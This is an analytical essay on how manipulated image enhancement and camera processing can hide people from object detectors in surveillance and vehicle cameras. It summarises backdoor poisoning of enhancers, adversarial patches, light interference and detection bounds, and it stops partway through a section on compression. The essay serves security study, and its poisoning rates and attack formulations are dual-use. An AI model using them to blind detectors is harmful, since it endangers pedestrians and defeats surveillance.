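# Object detectors and manipulated image enhancement in surveillance and vehicle cameras

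## How an image reaches an object detector

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a class such as "person" or "car", a rectangle around the object (the bounding box), and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Surveillance systems use detectors to raise alarms and search recordings. Vehicles use them to find pedestrians, other traffic and road signs.

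The image a detector receives differs a good deal from what the camera's sensor measured. An image signal processor (ISP), the hardware and software that turn raw sensor readings into a viewable image, first fills in missing colours, suppresses noise, adjusts the brightness and usually compresses the result. An enhancer is any stage or model that changes pixels to improve the image before recognition, and an AI-driven ISP uses a trained neural network for some or all of its processing. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) point out in *SoK*, a survey of camera security in autonomous vehicles, that security research has concentrated on the two ends of this chain, the scene and the recognition model. But an attacker who controls something in the middle may not need to touch the detector, though how much that matters depends on what each stage does.

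### From sensor to bounding box

Suppose a surveillance camera overlooks a car park at night, and a person in dark clothes is walking between two rows of cars. The camera's sensor is a grid of light-sensitive sites, each under a colour filter. In the common Bayer pattern, every block of four sites has one red filter, one blue and two green. The raw readings are linear, so twice the light gives twice the number, and they often have 12 bits (4,096 levels) or more. At night most readings fall in a narrow band at the bottom of that range, as Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe in *ILLRAW*, a proposal for running detectors on raw data. The person and the tarmac behind them may differ by only a few levels, with random noise of about the same size.

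The next steps always include demosaicing, but manufacturers order them differently and seldom publish the details. Each site recorded only one colour, so demosaicing estimates the remaining two thirds of the colour values from neighbouring sites. The estimates depend on edges falling in the same places in all three colours, and detail finer than the filter pattern comes out wrong or is lost. Before or after demosaicing, the ISP also balances the colours by multiplying each channel by a gain based on a guess about the lighting.

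Noise reduction is then meant to separate random variation from real detail. A conventional algorithm does this well when the noise follows the statistical pattern its designer expected. It does worse in deep shadow, where the person is, and where Wang and colleagues note that denoising can also remove fine structures. *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) takes as its baseline a standard pipeline in which demosaicing and denoising cause most of the distortion, because the colour and tone steps in that design are reversible.

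The view of the car park also includes a lamp that is far brighter than the ground. No single exposure captures both, so many cameras use temporal HDR fusion, which combines exposures of different lengths, taken one after another, into one image. Some sensors do this on the chip, before demosaicing. The lamp comes from the short exposure and the shadows from the long one. The method works only if the scene and its lighting stay the same between exposures. A walking person violates this condition slightly, and a flickering light violates it more. After fusion the camera discards the separate exposures, along with the evidence of whether they agreed.

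Tone mapping comes next, because a linear image of a night scene looks almost black. One common form, gamma compression, replaces each brightness p with A·p^γ, where A is positive and γ lies between 0 and 1. With A = 1 and γ = 0.45, a pixel at 1% of full brightness rises to about 13%, while one at 50% rises only to 73%. This increases contrast in the shadows and reduces it in the highlights. The ISP usually also cuts the values to 8 bits (256 levels), so some values that the sensor recorded as different round to the same number. Designers chose these steps for human eyes, but they tend to help detectors too. In *Dark-ISP*, Guo, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared detectors on raw low-light photographs. A detector with a small backbone network scored 59.7 on mean average precision, the standard accuracy measure, when the images were only demosaiced, and 63.6 after a default ISP.

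A learned enhancer may replace the denoiser or the whole ISP, or it may run afterwards as a separate model on a recorder or server. It relies on the scene resembling its training examples, and it removes whatever it learned from them to treat as damage.

The image is then compressed. JPEG describes small blocks of the image as sums of coarse and fine patterns and stores the fine ones less precisely, since viewers rarely notice the loss. Finally, the software shrinks the image to the detector's input size, on the assumption that the objects of interest will still be large enough to detect. If a frame 1,920 pixels wide is reduced to 640, a person 60 pixels tall becomes 20 pixels tall. The original sensor readings are normally gone by then. *Neural Invisibility Cloak* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which presents a compromised AI-driven ISP that erases people, treats these readings as temporary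 data that the camera neither saves nor passes on.

### How enhancers and detectors learn

Engineers train an enhancer on pairs. Each pair holds a degraded image x and a clear image y of the same scene. The simplest way to get one is to start from a clear photograph and add artificial noise, rain or haze. For a network that replaces the entire ISP, the pair can be a raw capture and a photograph of the same view from a better camera. The network f produces its own version f(x), and a reconstruction loss measures how far that is from the target:

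loss = |f(x) − y|

taken pixel by pixel and averaged. If the target pixel is 100 and the network outputs 90, that pixel contributes 10. Training adjusts the network's internal weights, over many pairs, to bring the average down.

The loss has no term for objects, so an error on a face counts as much as an equal error on tarmac. When several clear images could match the input, a compromise between them gives the lowest loss, and it looks blurred. The second image in each training pair defines what counts as clear. A person who controls the pairs, or the training itself, decides what the network learns to restore.

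To prepare a detector's training images, an annotator marks every object with its class and the corner coordinates of a box around it. Training then reduces the detector's errors in predicting both. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family predict classes and boxes directly, while two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify them. Most detectors learn from finished colour images like those an ISP produces, and Wang and colleagues report that training conventional designs on raw data usually lowers their accuracy. Such a detector is therefore fitted to the output of some camera pipeline, even if nobody intended this.

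A clean-trained detector is one whose training data and weights nobody has tampered with. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) write the whole system as g(h(x)), where x is the raw reading, g is the recognition model, and h is everything between them. "Clean-trained" describes g and means that nobody has planted a hidden response in it. The whole history of the weights has to be clean, because Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) found in *BadDet* that further training on untampered images did not remove hidden behaviour from a detector that already had it. A company that downloads a detector therefore cannot call it clean just because the company retrained it on its own trustworthy pictures.

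Training a detector on clean data does not ensure that h(x) still shows what was in the scene. The detector can also still fail under unfamiliar lighting or on patterns computed to confuse it. *Bridge Damage Detection from Low-Light UAV Imagery via Degradation-Aware Mixture-of-Experts Enhancement* (2026) reports on a comparison of enhancers in which detectors were trained once on normally lit images and then held fixed, so that any difference in the detections came from the enhancer. An attacker upstream of the detector likewise changes the images it receives while the detector itself stays the same.

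### Four ways to lose the same person

The person in the car park can disappear from the detector's output in four different ways, which papers describe in similar terms.

The detector itself may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern or object, called the trigger. Attackers often plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means adding altered examples to the training set so that the model learns the behaviour they want. The share of altered examples is the poisoning rate. Here the person wears a shirt that acts as the trigger. The recording shows them clearly, and a guard at the screen would notice them, but the detector draws no box. Ma, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) achieved this with ordinary shop-bought T-shirts in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World*,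 and the detectors' accuracy on clean data did not reveal the backdoor. By definition, a detector with clean training does not have such a backdoor.

The backdoor may instead be in the enhancer. In a removal attack, the enhancer replaces an object in the output image with plausible background. The person is still present in the raw readings, but the finished image shows tarmac in their place. The detector works properly and finds no one, because no one is in the image it receives. The guard also sees an empty car park.

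A detector can also miss a person when neither model has been tampered with. An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make an untampered model fail, and the person might carry one as a printed pattern that the camera processes in the ordinary way. The processing strongly affects whether this works. Phan and colleagues showed that an image signal processor (ISP) can destroy, introduce or amplify such patterns, so a pattern may cause errors with one camera but not another, even when both run the same recognition model. Their experiments used classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, so applying the result to a detector that misses a pedestrian is an inference.

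In the remaining case, the attacker physically interferes with how the image is formed and needs no knowledge of a trained model. Someone outside the fence points a pulsing light at the camera. The exposures then give inconsistent measurements of the scene's brightness, and fusing them produces a frame that is too dark or washed out. A person in the scene disappears along with much of their surroundings. This is easier to notice than if only the person were missing, but an operator may blame a faulty lamp or camera. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this kind of interference on real cameras in *Lights, Camera, Attack*.

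Upstream manipulation is a deliberate change to the image, or to the stage that produces it, before the detector receives the image. It includes the compromised enhancer, the perturbation and the pulsing light, but not the backdoored detector. An audit of model weights could in principle find a backdoor in the detector or the enhancer, but it would not reveal an attack that used a printed pattern or a lamp.

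### Measuring images and measuring detections

Researchers judge enhancers mainly by comparing their output with a clear reference image. The oldest measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a pixel-level measure in decibels of how closely an image matches a reference. *REVIVE* (2026), a framework for recovering images from vandalised vehicle cameras, gives the usual formula:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

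MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 for 8-bit images, and MSE is the mean squared difference between the two images. A higher PSNR is better.

Because PSNR is calculated from the average error across the frame, it can stay high even when a small object disappears. In a frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, about 2.07 million in all, the distant person might fill a patch of 20 by 50 pixels and differ from the tarmac behind by 40 levels. If the person is erased and every other pixel is perfect, the squared error is 1,600 on 1,000 pixels and zero elsewhere, so the MSE is 0.77 and the PSNR is about 49 dB. That is far higher than the 33.4 dB that Zhu and colleagues measured for an untampered denoising network on a standard test set. If the erasure happens inside a restoration that would otherwise have scored 33.4 dB, the score falls to about 33.3 dB.

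The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and averages the results. Identical images score 1. The averaging also dilutes the effect of a small missing object. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes both images through a pretrained network and measures the distance between their internal features, so lower is better. It tracks human judgement of texture more closely than PSNR does, but *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) concludes that it does not reliably reflect whether the content is right. The experiments in *HalluGen* (2025) support this. On industrial inspection photographs and brain scans, PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all gave better scores to images with invented content than to correct but slightly blurred images.

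These scores also depend on which reference image the researcher picks. Tests of ordinary denoising use a reference that contains everything in the scene, while tests of removal attacks often use the empty background, in which case a high PSNR means a thorough removal. Zhu and colleagues compute such scores only over the altered region, because the rest of the frame would otherwise dominate them. A camera in service has no clear reference, so none of the three measures can be computed there.

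The detection rate is the share of images containing an object in which the detector reports it. If a person is in view for 200 frames and the detector reports them in 190, the rate is 95%. Mean average precision (mAP) also takes false alarms and box positions into account. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by their combined area. Two boxes of 20 by 50 pixels, shifted sideways by 5 pixels, share 750 pixels out of 1,250, so their IoU is 0.6, which passes the common IoU threshold of 0.5. As the confidence threshold falls, the detector finds more of the real objects (higher recall) but usually makes more false reports (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve for one class, and mAP is the mean over classes.

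Both figures depend on the accuracy of the list of true objects. If annotators work from the enhanced frames, they will not label a person the enhancer has removed, and the detector will be scored as correct when it misses that person too. The labels have to come from the scene itself or from images that the suspect stage has not processed.

Even without an attacker, improving an image's quality does not always improve detection. On one underwater dataset, *A Dual-Branch Collaborative Framework for Joint Optimization of Underwater Image Enhancement* (2026) found no simple positive relation between the two, and a standard contrast enhancement lowered mAP from 0.794 to 0.769. In *TaskGuard*, Pham (2026) degraded 200 photographs with noise, blur, synthetic rain and defocus to make 2,400 test cases, restored each with an untampered network, and ran an untampered detector before and after restoration.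 In 18.1% of cases, restoration made the detector miss more objects or lowered its score for that image. In one case the restored picture looked cleaner, but the detector relabelled a correctly identified cow as a horse, with higher confidence. Yet restoring every image still gave better average precision than the selective policy Pham designed to avoid such losses. An average over a test set can rise even as the detector misses particular objects, which matters when a security camera has only one person to find.

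People who accept all of this can still disagree about the danger. One view is that a detector is affected by whatever happens to the image before it arrives, so training on clean data gives no protection once the image is false. Another is that the danger is small outside the laboratory, because an attack needs practical conditions such as access to the camera's software, a clear line of sight and the right light. A third is that enhancement on balance helps detectors by making people visible in the dark, and may also protect detectors by removing hostile patterns from the image.

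## The view that a detector inherits whatever happens upstream

This view is based on the enhancer running before the detector. If x is the camera image, G the enhancer and D the detector, the system outputs D(G(x)), so D never receives x. If G has replaced the person in the car park with tarmac, D has to detect the person from an image that no longer shows them.

### Why clean training does not help

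Suppose the car park camera captures one frame with the person between the cars and another of the same spot a minute later, after the person has left. If a compromised enhancer turns both frames into exactly the same picture, the detector gives the same answer for both. It therefore either misses the intruder in the first frame or raises a false alarm on the second.

This holds for every possible detector, including one with a larger network or a cleaner training set, because the argument does not depend on how D learned.

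Information theory has a general version of this point, called the data processing inequality. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, apply it to image classifiers. Write y for the true class, x for the original image and z for the processed one. If the processing works from x alone, then

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They also prove that, with two classes, the best possible classifier makes at least as many errors on z as on x.

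Yet enhancement often improves recognition, and Turgeman and Tirer explain why. Real classifiers learn from a limited number of examples, so they fall short of the best possible classifier. In a simplified model with equal numbers of examples from two classes, a suitable processing step lowers the error for any finite training set. In a simulation with 10,000 training examples, the relative reduction in error was roughly 5 or 6%. Denoising small, noisy photographs before classification also reduced errors. An enhancer can therefore bring a real detector closer to the best performance the image permits, but it cannot raise that limit. A compromised enhancer can lower the limit almost to nothing. These results apply only loosely to detectors, which must also locate objects. Turgeman and Tirer also retrained the classifier on the processed images, whereas a detector behind a compromised enhancer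 is usually not retrained.

### A ceiling on the detection rate

An enhancer will seldom turn two scenes into exactly the same picture, so the argument needs a version for pictures that are merely alike. Let P be the distribution of enhanced images when the person is in the scene, meaning how often each possible image comes out. Let Q be the distribution when the same scene is empty. The total variation distance between them is

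TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

with the sum taken over all possible images z. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no image could come from both. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of images.

The bound follows from this largest gap. Any detector divides the possible images into a set A, for which it reports a person, and the rest. Its detection rate, or hit rate, is P(A). Its false-alarm rate, the share of empty scenes in which it reports a person, is Q(A). The difference between the two cannot be larger than the largest gap over all sets, so

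detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

In the university lecture notes *Information and Coding Theory*, Tulsiani (2025) proves a slightly more general result that also covers tests with a graded score. Requiring the detector to place its box correctly can only lower the detection rate.

Suppose the distance is 0.03 and the operator tolerates false alarms in 1% of empty frames. The detection rate is then at most 1% + 3% = 4%. To find the person in 95% of frames, the detector would have to raise false alarms in at least 92% of empty ones, which would make the system impractical.

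A hypothetical enhancer shows where these few percent come from. When a person is present, it outputs bare tarmac 97% of the time and tarmac with a stray shadow 3% of the time. When nobody is there, it always outputs bare tarmac. The total variation distance (TV) between the two cases is ½ · (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03. A detector that reports a person whenever it finds the shadow has a detection rate of 3% and no false alarms, which exactly meets the bound, so the bound is not overcautious. If the detector also raises an alarm at random on 1% of the bare frames, its detection rate rises to 3.97%, just under the new ceiling of 4%. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), a paper on finding hidden structure in random networks, uses the general rule that the best test's miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to 1 − TV. For the shadow detector, these rates are 97% and 0%.

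The calculation is for a single image, but a camera records many. Tulsiani treats a series of observations as one larger observation, and the distance between two such series can be much greater than between single frames. If each frame independently had a 3% chance of showing the shadow, at least one of 100 frames would show it 95% of the time. Detecting a slight difference in frequency takes more observations. Tulsiani's example is telling a fair coin from one that lands heads slightly more often. If ε is the difference in the chance of heads, identifying either coin with 90% reliability takes at least 8/(25ε²) tosses, or about 356 when ε is 0.03. But successive video frames are far from independent. An enhancer that hides the shadow in one frame will probably hide it in the next, so a longer recording helps less than these figures suggest.

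For real images the distance is hard to establish. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies the same inequality to software meant to detect AI-written essays, and explains why experiments with a classifier cannot show that the distance is small. If a classifier is given equal numbers of the two kinds and sorts a share *a* of them correctly, the distance is at least 2*a* − 1. An accuracy of 60% therefore means the distance is at least 0.2, but an accuracy of 50% gives a lower bound of zero, which is uninformative because the classifier may simply be poor.

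The same caution applies to removal attacks. If a well-known detector misses the person in every test, the experiment shows only that this detector fails on these images. The claim that nobody could recover the person needs evidence about the images themselves. An attacker, however, only needs to defeat the detector that the victim has installed.

### What can still give the person away

A person affects more of a picture than the pixels their body covers. *EffectLearner* (2026), a proposal for removing objects from video, lists other places to check: shadows, reflections in water or polished surfaces, light that the object emits or blocks, duplicates in mirrors, and physical traces such as ripples, smoke and dust. In the car park, the lamp throws the person's shadow across the tarmac, and the car doors may reflect their legs. An enhancer that fills in only the outline of the body leaves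 the shadow and any reflection in place, and the distance between P and Q stays large.

Object-removal tools still make mistakes with shadows and reflections. *DORS* (2026) reports that its own method, designed for crowded scenes, left behind a shadow and a reflection after removing the objects they belonged to, among other failures. *Precise Object and Effect Removal with Adaptive Target-Aware Attention* (2025) reports that its model removes objects consistently but, where shadows overlap, sometimes leaves the removed object's shadow or deletes a neighbour's.

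*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports the same problem in driving footage from which researchers erased vehicles and other key objects to see how driving models would respond. They had to discard cases in which the edit left traces, such as the red glare from the taillight of an erased car. All these tools have an advantage over a compromised enhancer because someone supplies a mask marking what to remove. The examples show that traces can survive, but not how often they do.

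However, a leftover shadow does not necessarily help a detector trained on clean images. That detector learned from boxes around people, so it is unlikely to report a shadow with nobody attached. The shadow improves the best result a detector could achieve in principle, but to benefit from it, the defender would have to train a detector on such traces or add a separate check for them.

The surroundings can also give clues to what is missing. *Common Inpainted Objects In-N-Out of Context* (2025) describes a model that predicts an object's class from its context. On 2,402 images, the correct class out of 80 was among the model's top three predictions 31.89% of the time and among its top five 42.80% of the time. Picking classes at random would give 3.75% and 6.25%, although this comparison favours the model because some classes are far more common than others. Because context can be informative,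 the bound requires P and Q to describe the same places. If P came from pavements and Q from motorways, the distance between them would be large even after a perfect removal, because people walk on pavements. With a fixed camera, the background is nearly the same in every frame, so it provides little information about whether someone is there at a given moment.

The argument is also weaker when G alters the object without removing it. Suppose the enhancer adds a faint pattern to the person's coat that makes one detector miss them. A guard would still see the person, and so might another detector. P and Q are then far apart and the ceiling is close to 100%, so the failure comes from D's own weaknesses, and a sturdier detector could help. *BadSR* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor closer to this kind, which hides a target image's features in an output that looks much like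 the original, and tests its effect on classification and object detection.

Finally, D may have an input that does not pass through G. A vehicle with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, can register an obstacle that its camera image lacks. In *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022), researchers looked for empty regions in the LiDAR data and traced them back to the objects that blocked the laser. Stored raw images could serve a similar purpose for a surveillance camera. The system is then D(G(x), s), where s is the extra evidence, and the relevant distance is between pairs of image and evidence, which is never smaller than the distance between the images alone.

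### Datta and Shadbolt's self-obfuscation attack

Datta and Shadbolt (2022), in *Hiding Behind Backdoors*, demonstrated an early attack on the enhancer. They targeted EDSR, a super-resolution neural network that enlarges a small image and fills in plausible detail. They call this a self-obfuscation attack because a person uses it to make someone else's software obscure them. They reasoned, as in the composition argument, that no later stage could use information the enhancer had destroyed.

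Datta and Shadbolt trained EDSR on DIV2K, which has 800 training images and 100 validation images. Each training pair consists of a sharp photograph and a reduced copy. To plant the backdoor, they added a digital trigger to the reduced copy in some pairs and obscured part or all of the sharp photograph.

The experiments covered people, backpacks and cars, each with its own trigger. A separate segmentation network, which labels every pixel by object, found these objects in the training images. Datta and Shadbolt then applied random noise or blur to either the object alone or the whole scene. They tested the result on images from the training set ("seen") and on validation images ("unseen").

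All results in the table are PSNR in decibels. In the two rows without a backdoor, the network's output is compared with the clear photograph. In the other rows, the object columns compare the output with the obscured picture the attacker wanted, so a high number means the attack worked. The "no trigger" column shows how well the network restored ordinary images. P is the share of the target object's training images that Datta and Shadbolt poisoned.

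| What the network learned to obscure | Test images | P | No trigger | Person | Backpack | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (normal training) | – | – | 34.8 | 32.1 | 29.3 | 33.5 |
| Nothing, random noise added to the object | – | – | 32.9 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 28.9 |
| Object, with noise | unseen | 0.4 | 32.5 | 24.3 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Object, with noise | seen | 0.4 | 32.7 | 26.2 | 25.4 | 26.6 |
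| Object, with blur | seen | 0.4 | 33.4 | 22.1 | 16.2 | 18.5 |
| Whole scene, with noise | unseen | 0.4 | 31.2 | 27.7 | 19.4 | 21.9 |
| Whole scene, with noise | unseen | 0.8 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 16.5 | 20.8 |
| Whole scene, with noise | unseen | 1.0 | 32.5 | 30.7 | 21.4 | 26.5 |
| Whole scene, with noise | seen | 0.4 | 33.7 | 28.2 | 26.7 | 27.9 |
| Whole scene, with blur | seen | 0.4 | 33.4 | 24.5 | 19.5 | 22.6 |

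On ordinary images, the poisoned networks scored between 31.2 and 33.7 dB, compared with 34.8 dB after normal training. Datta and Shadbolt regard these figures as similar. The largest gap, 3.6 dB, means the mean squared error more than doubled, but a customer with no untampered copy for comparison would have little reason to suspect tampering. Datta and Shadbolt also describe the effect of plain random noise as minimal, though it lowered the score for cars by 4.6 dB.

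The most informative test added noise only to the object, in images the network had not seen. The score was 24.3 dB for people but only 6.7 dB for backpacks and 8.6 dB for cars. On a brightness scale from 0 to 255, the typical errors were about 16, 118 and 95 levels. The output was therefore fairly close to what the attacker wanted for people, but nowhere near it for backpacks and cars.

Datta and Shadbolt explain this by how much the network has to learn. It only has to recognise the trigger to obscure a whole scene, but to obscure an object it must also learn from the poisoned examples which pixels belong to the object, without being given an outline. It had far more of these examples for people than for cars or backpacks. Of the 800 training images, 303 contained people, 51 cars and 22 backpacks. With P at 0.4, the poisoning rate over the whole training set was 15.15% for people (about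 121 images), 2.55% for cars (about 20) and 1.1% for backpacks (about 9).

Other rows of the table support this explanation. On training images, the network obscured all three objects about equally well, scoring 25.4 to 26.6 dB. It could apparently memorise where a backpack was in nine pictures without learning to find one in a new picture. When the noise covered the whole scene, so that the network no longer had to locate the object, scores on unseen images rose by about 13 dB for backpacks and cars but only 3.4 dB for people. Blur was harder to learn than noise throughout, probably because a blurred patch depends on the picture beneath it.

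The number of poisoned images also seems to matter more than the kind of object. In the whole-scene tests on unseen images, about 20 poisoned images of cars gave 21.9 dB, and 22 of backpacks gave 21.4 dB. Using 51 images of cars gave 26.5 dB, close to the 27.7 dB from 121 images of people.

This evidence has gaps. The direct test would have been to hide only one object and vary the number of poisoned examples for it, but Datta and Shadbolt never did this. The setting P also controlled the size and density of the trigger, so more poisoning always came with a more prominent trigger. They write that scores rise with the poisoning rate, but for backpacks and cars the scores fell when P went from 0.4 to 0.8 and recovered only at 1.0. This may be due to chance, since only about three of the 100 validation images show a backpack and six show a car if they have the same mix as the training images.

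It is also unclear which pixels the scores cover. Datta and Shadbolt define success by the change in the object's region but describe PSNR as a comparison with the whole obscured image. Suppose a backpack fills 5% of the frame, the network leaves it untouched, and it differs from the intended noise by 100 levels. If the rest of the frame is perfect, the whole frame still scores about 21 dB. A score of 6.7 dB therefore suggests either that they measured the object's region alone or that the network spoiled much more of the picture than the backpack. If they did measure the whole frame, the 24.3 dB for people is weaker evidence of success than it looks, because a network that did not respond to the trigger could score nearly as well.

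Datta and Shadbolt tested only the similarity between images, whatever area they measured. They did not run a detector on the output, so they did not show that one would miss the person. Noise over the body would probably defeat a detector trained on ordinary photographs. But a person-shaped patch of noise is strong evidence that someone is there, and so is a whole frame that turns to noise when someone arrives. A guard would notice either immediately. In terms of the bound, P and Q remain far apart, so this is not a removal attack.

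The attacker in these experiments also had extensive access to the training data. Datta and Shadbolt assumed that the attacker supplied every training image containing the target object, and the successful case with people required altering 15.15% of the training set. In later work, Zhu and colleagues assumed that an attacker who can only tamper with training data would alter at most about 10%. In a much larger training set, 121 images would be a tiny share, and the experiment does not show whether success depends on the share of images altered or the number.

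Datta and Shadbolt also used purely digital triggers, inserted directly into the image files. They acknowledge that a real trigger would look different depending on its position and the lighting, and might be partly hidden. They tested one enhancement network and applied the trigger only to the most frequent object in each image. Later researchers, including Zhu and colleagues, used physical triggers and ran detectors on the enhanced images.

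## The view that practical conditions limit the danger

A sceptic can accept the composition argument and still doubt that it matters much in practice. The argument starts from an image that is already false, and the sceptic asks how an attacker would produce such an image with someone else's camera and how long the deception would last.

Suppose the person in the car park wears a printed pattern meant to hide them from the detector. The light is poor, and the camera is 40 metres away, so the pattern covers few pixels. The lens blurs it, the ISP changes its colours, and denoising and compression may remove its fine detail. The fabric folds as the person walks. The attacker probably does not know which detector the site uses, and the pattern has to keep working until the person has left. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues reviewed 94 attacks in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart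 Systems* (2023). They note that most research still concerns digital attacks, in which the attacker edits pixels directly, and attribute this to how hard it is to make physical attacks work despite changing light, distorted shapes and the limits of cameras.

### Conditions that multiply

If an attack needs several conditions A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on to hold together, its chance of success is a product:

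P(success) = P(A₁) · P(A₂ given A₁) · P(A₃ given A₁ and A₂) · …

If an attack needs six conditions and each is met 80% of the time, it works 26% of the time, but this falls below 2% if each is met only half the time. Laboratory tests often guarantee most of the conditions in advance, for instance by using a known detector at a fixed distance. The sceptics' best argument is that the success rate in such a test may be only one of the probabilities that have to be multiplied together.

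The attack is even harder to sustain over time. A person in view for 10 seconds appears in 250 frames at 25 frames per second. If the pattern hides them in 99% of frames, and the result in each frame is independent, the chance of staying hidden in all 250 is about 8%. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, conclude that tests on isolated frames cannot reliably establish how robust a surveillance system is. They list distance and differences between camera pipelines among the open problems.

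But the chance is 8% only if a single detection raises the alarm. An operator troubled by false alarms might require three detections in a row, which would lower the chance to about 0.02% under the same assumptions. In real video, though, a pattern that fails because the person has turned sideways will probably fail for a second or more, long enough to satisfy either rule.

The product of these probabilities is also easy to misuse, because the conditions depend on one another and on how well the attacker prepares. Someone who buys the same camera and rehearses at night from the right distance has dealt with several conditions at once. This is easier with a fixed camera than a moving one. An attacker may also try repeatedly, so a small chance of success on each attempt adds up. Repetition doesn't help an intruder whom a guard catches on the first attempt, but it matters for attacks that carry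 no penalty for failure.

Measurements suggest that some of the factors are higher than a sceptic might expect. Guesmi et al. (2024), in *DAP*, designed a clothing patch that allows for creases. It succeeded up to 82.28% of the time in digital tests against one detector, YOLOv7, and 65% in physical tests against a smaller one running on smart cameras. Because the detectors differ, the gap does not measure how much effectiveness the patch lost in physical use. *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes a defence for detectors that find vehicles in aerial images, also tests the effect of motion blur. Driving real cars fast in a small space was too dangerous, so the researchers used palm-sized models with pull-back motors. A printed patch reduced an undefended detector's confidence to 0.01 in the original set-up and to 0.11 with motion blur. The blur weakened the attack only slightly, though results from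 toy cars may not carry over to real traffic.

Not knowing the detector seems a more serious obstacle. Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024), in *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection*, point out that a patch made for one network may not work on another, although patches made with larger networks transferred better. *UV-Attack* (2025), which models how clothing moves with the body, had a 49.5% success rate against YOLOv8 without access to the detector's internals.

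### Attacks that fit one camera

Earlier researchers usually computed a pattern for the recognition model and assumed that the camera would preserve it. In 2021, Phan and colleagues included the camera in the calculation.

To compute a perturbation, an attacker works out whether a slight change to each pixel would push the model towards the wrong answer. The attacker can do this with calculus for a neural network, but not for a hardware ISP, a closed chip whose inputs and outputs are all the attacker can observe. Phan and colleagues therefore trained a neural network, the proxy, to imitate the chip. They gave both the same raw images and adjusted the proxy until its pictures matched the chip's. The attacker can then use the proxy in the calculation instead of the chip.

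Their first proxy produced convincing pictures but often gave poor directions for the attack. They trained it further on slightly perturbed versions of the images they planned to attack, after running each one through the real ISP. The attack then searched for a small perturbation δ that minimised

L(g(h_A(x + δ)), t) + Σ L(g(h_i(x + δ)), g(h_i(x)))

Here x is the raw image, g the classifier, h_A the ISP under attack and t the wrong label the attacker wants. L measures how far the classifier's output is from the desired one. The first term falls as the output for camera A gets closer to t. The sum covers the other ISPs, h_i, and stays low if the attack leaves the output for each of them unchanged. Without the sum, the attack would not be designed to spare other cameras.

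Phan and colleagues displayed 1,000 photographs on a monitor and captured them with a camera. They processed the raw images with two hardware ISPs and two simple software ones, and gave all the results to the same classifier. The table gives the results for the hardware ISPs. "Success" means the classifier gave the attacker's label, and "transfer" means it misclassified the image when the other hardware ISP was used.

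| ISP under attack | Success, others not spared | Transfer, others not spared | Success, others spared | Transfer, others spared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movidius Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% | 92.2% | 4.3% |
| ARM Mali C71 | 94.4% | 34.3% | 93.8% | 4.8% |

The attack therefore worked almost as well when it had to spare the second camera. Phan and colleagues also define a stricter measure, which counts an attack as successful only if the other cameras' predictions and confidence stay nearly the same. The figure of more than 87% in their discussion probably refers to this stricter measure.

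The results for attacks not designed to spare other cameras support the sceptic. About two thirds or more of these perturbations had no effect on the label when the same raw image went through the other chip. One reason is that ISPs suppress different things. In one example, the ARM chip weakened the perturbation in dark parts of the image where the others did not. An attacker who prepares for the wrong camera, or targets a site with several makes of camera, will often fail.

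The same property lets an attacker choose a victim. A pattern that affects only one manufacturer's cameras could go undetected in a safety test that used another manufacturer's equipment. It could also affect one company's vehicles and no others, so other drivers' recordings would show nothing unusual. Variety among cameras reduces the number of victims, but it does not protect the owner of the camera the attacker has studied.

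In the tests on the image signal processor (ISP), Phan and colleagues added the perturbation to the raw image after capture, so a real attacker would need access to the inside of the camera, between the sensor and the ISP. They also tailored each perturbation to a known image, whereas a walking person produces a new image in every frame. In a separate experiment, they displayed the perturbation on a monitor and photographed it, so it had to pass through the lens and the rest of the camera. This attack succeeded about 90% of the time on the targeted lens and transferred to a second lens less than 10% of the time. But the perturbation had to be stronger to survive the capture, and the camera stood on a tripod facing the screen.

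The targets in all these tests were classifiers. A detector considers many overlapping regions, so an attacker who wants to hide a person has to suppress every box that would reveal them. Later work has at least shown that the camera need not prevent attacks on detectors either. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection*, Wei et al. (2024) trained a patch against a simulated ISP while repeatedly adjusting the ISP's settings to defeat the patch. The patch hid people from detectors in images taken with two cameras and four smartphones.

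### Triggers that compression destroys

Compression is another barrier that was not designed for security. Attackers who want a trigger to be invisible often hide it in very fine image detail, which compression discards. Li, Chen and Chen (2026) studied how this affects data poisoning in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*. In their scenario, an attacker releases a poisoned set of images, which the victim downloads as compressed files and uses to train a classifier.

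The table shows their results for small pictures of traffic signs, using one classifier and a neural-network codec (a program that compresses and restores images). The attack success rate is how often the classifier gives the attacker's label to test images containing the trigger.

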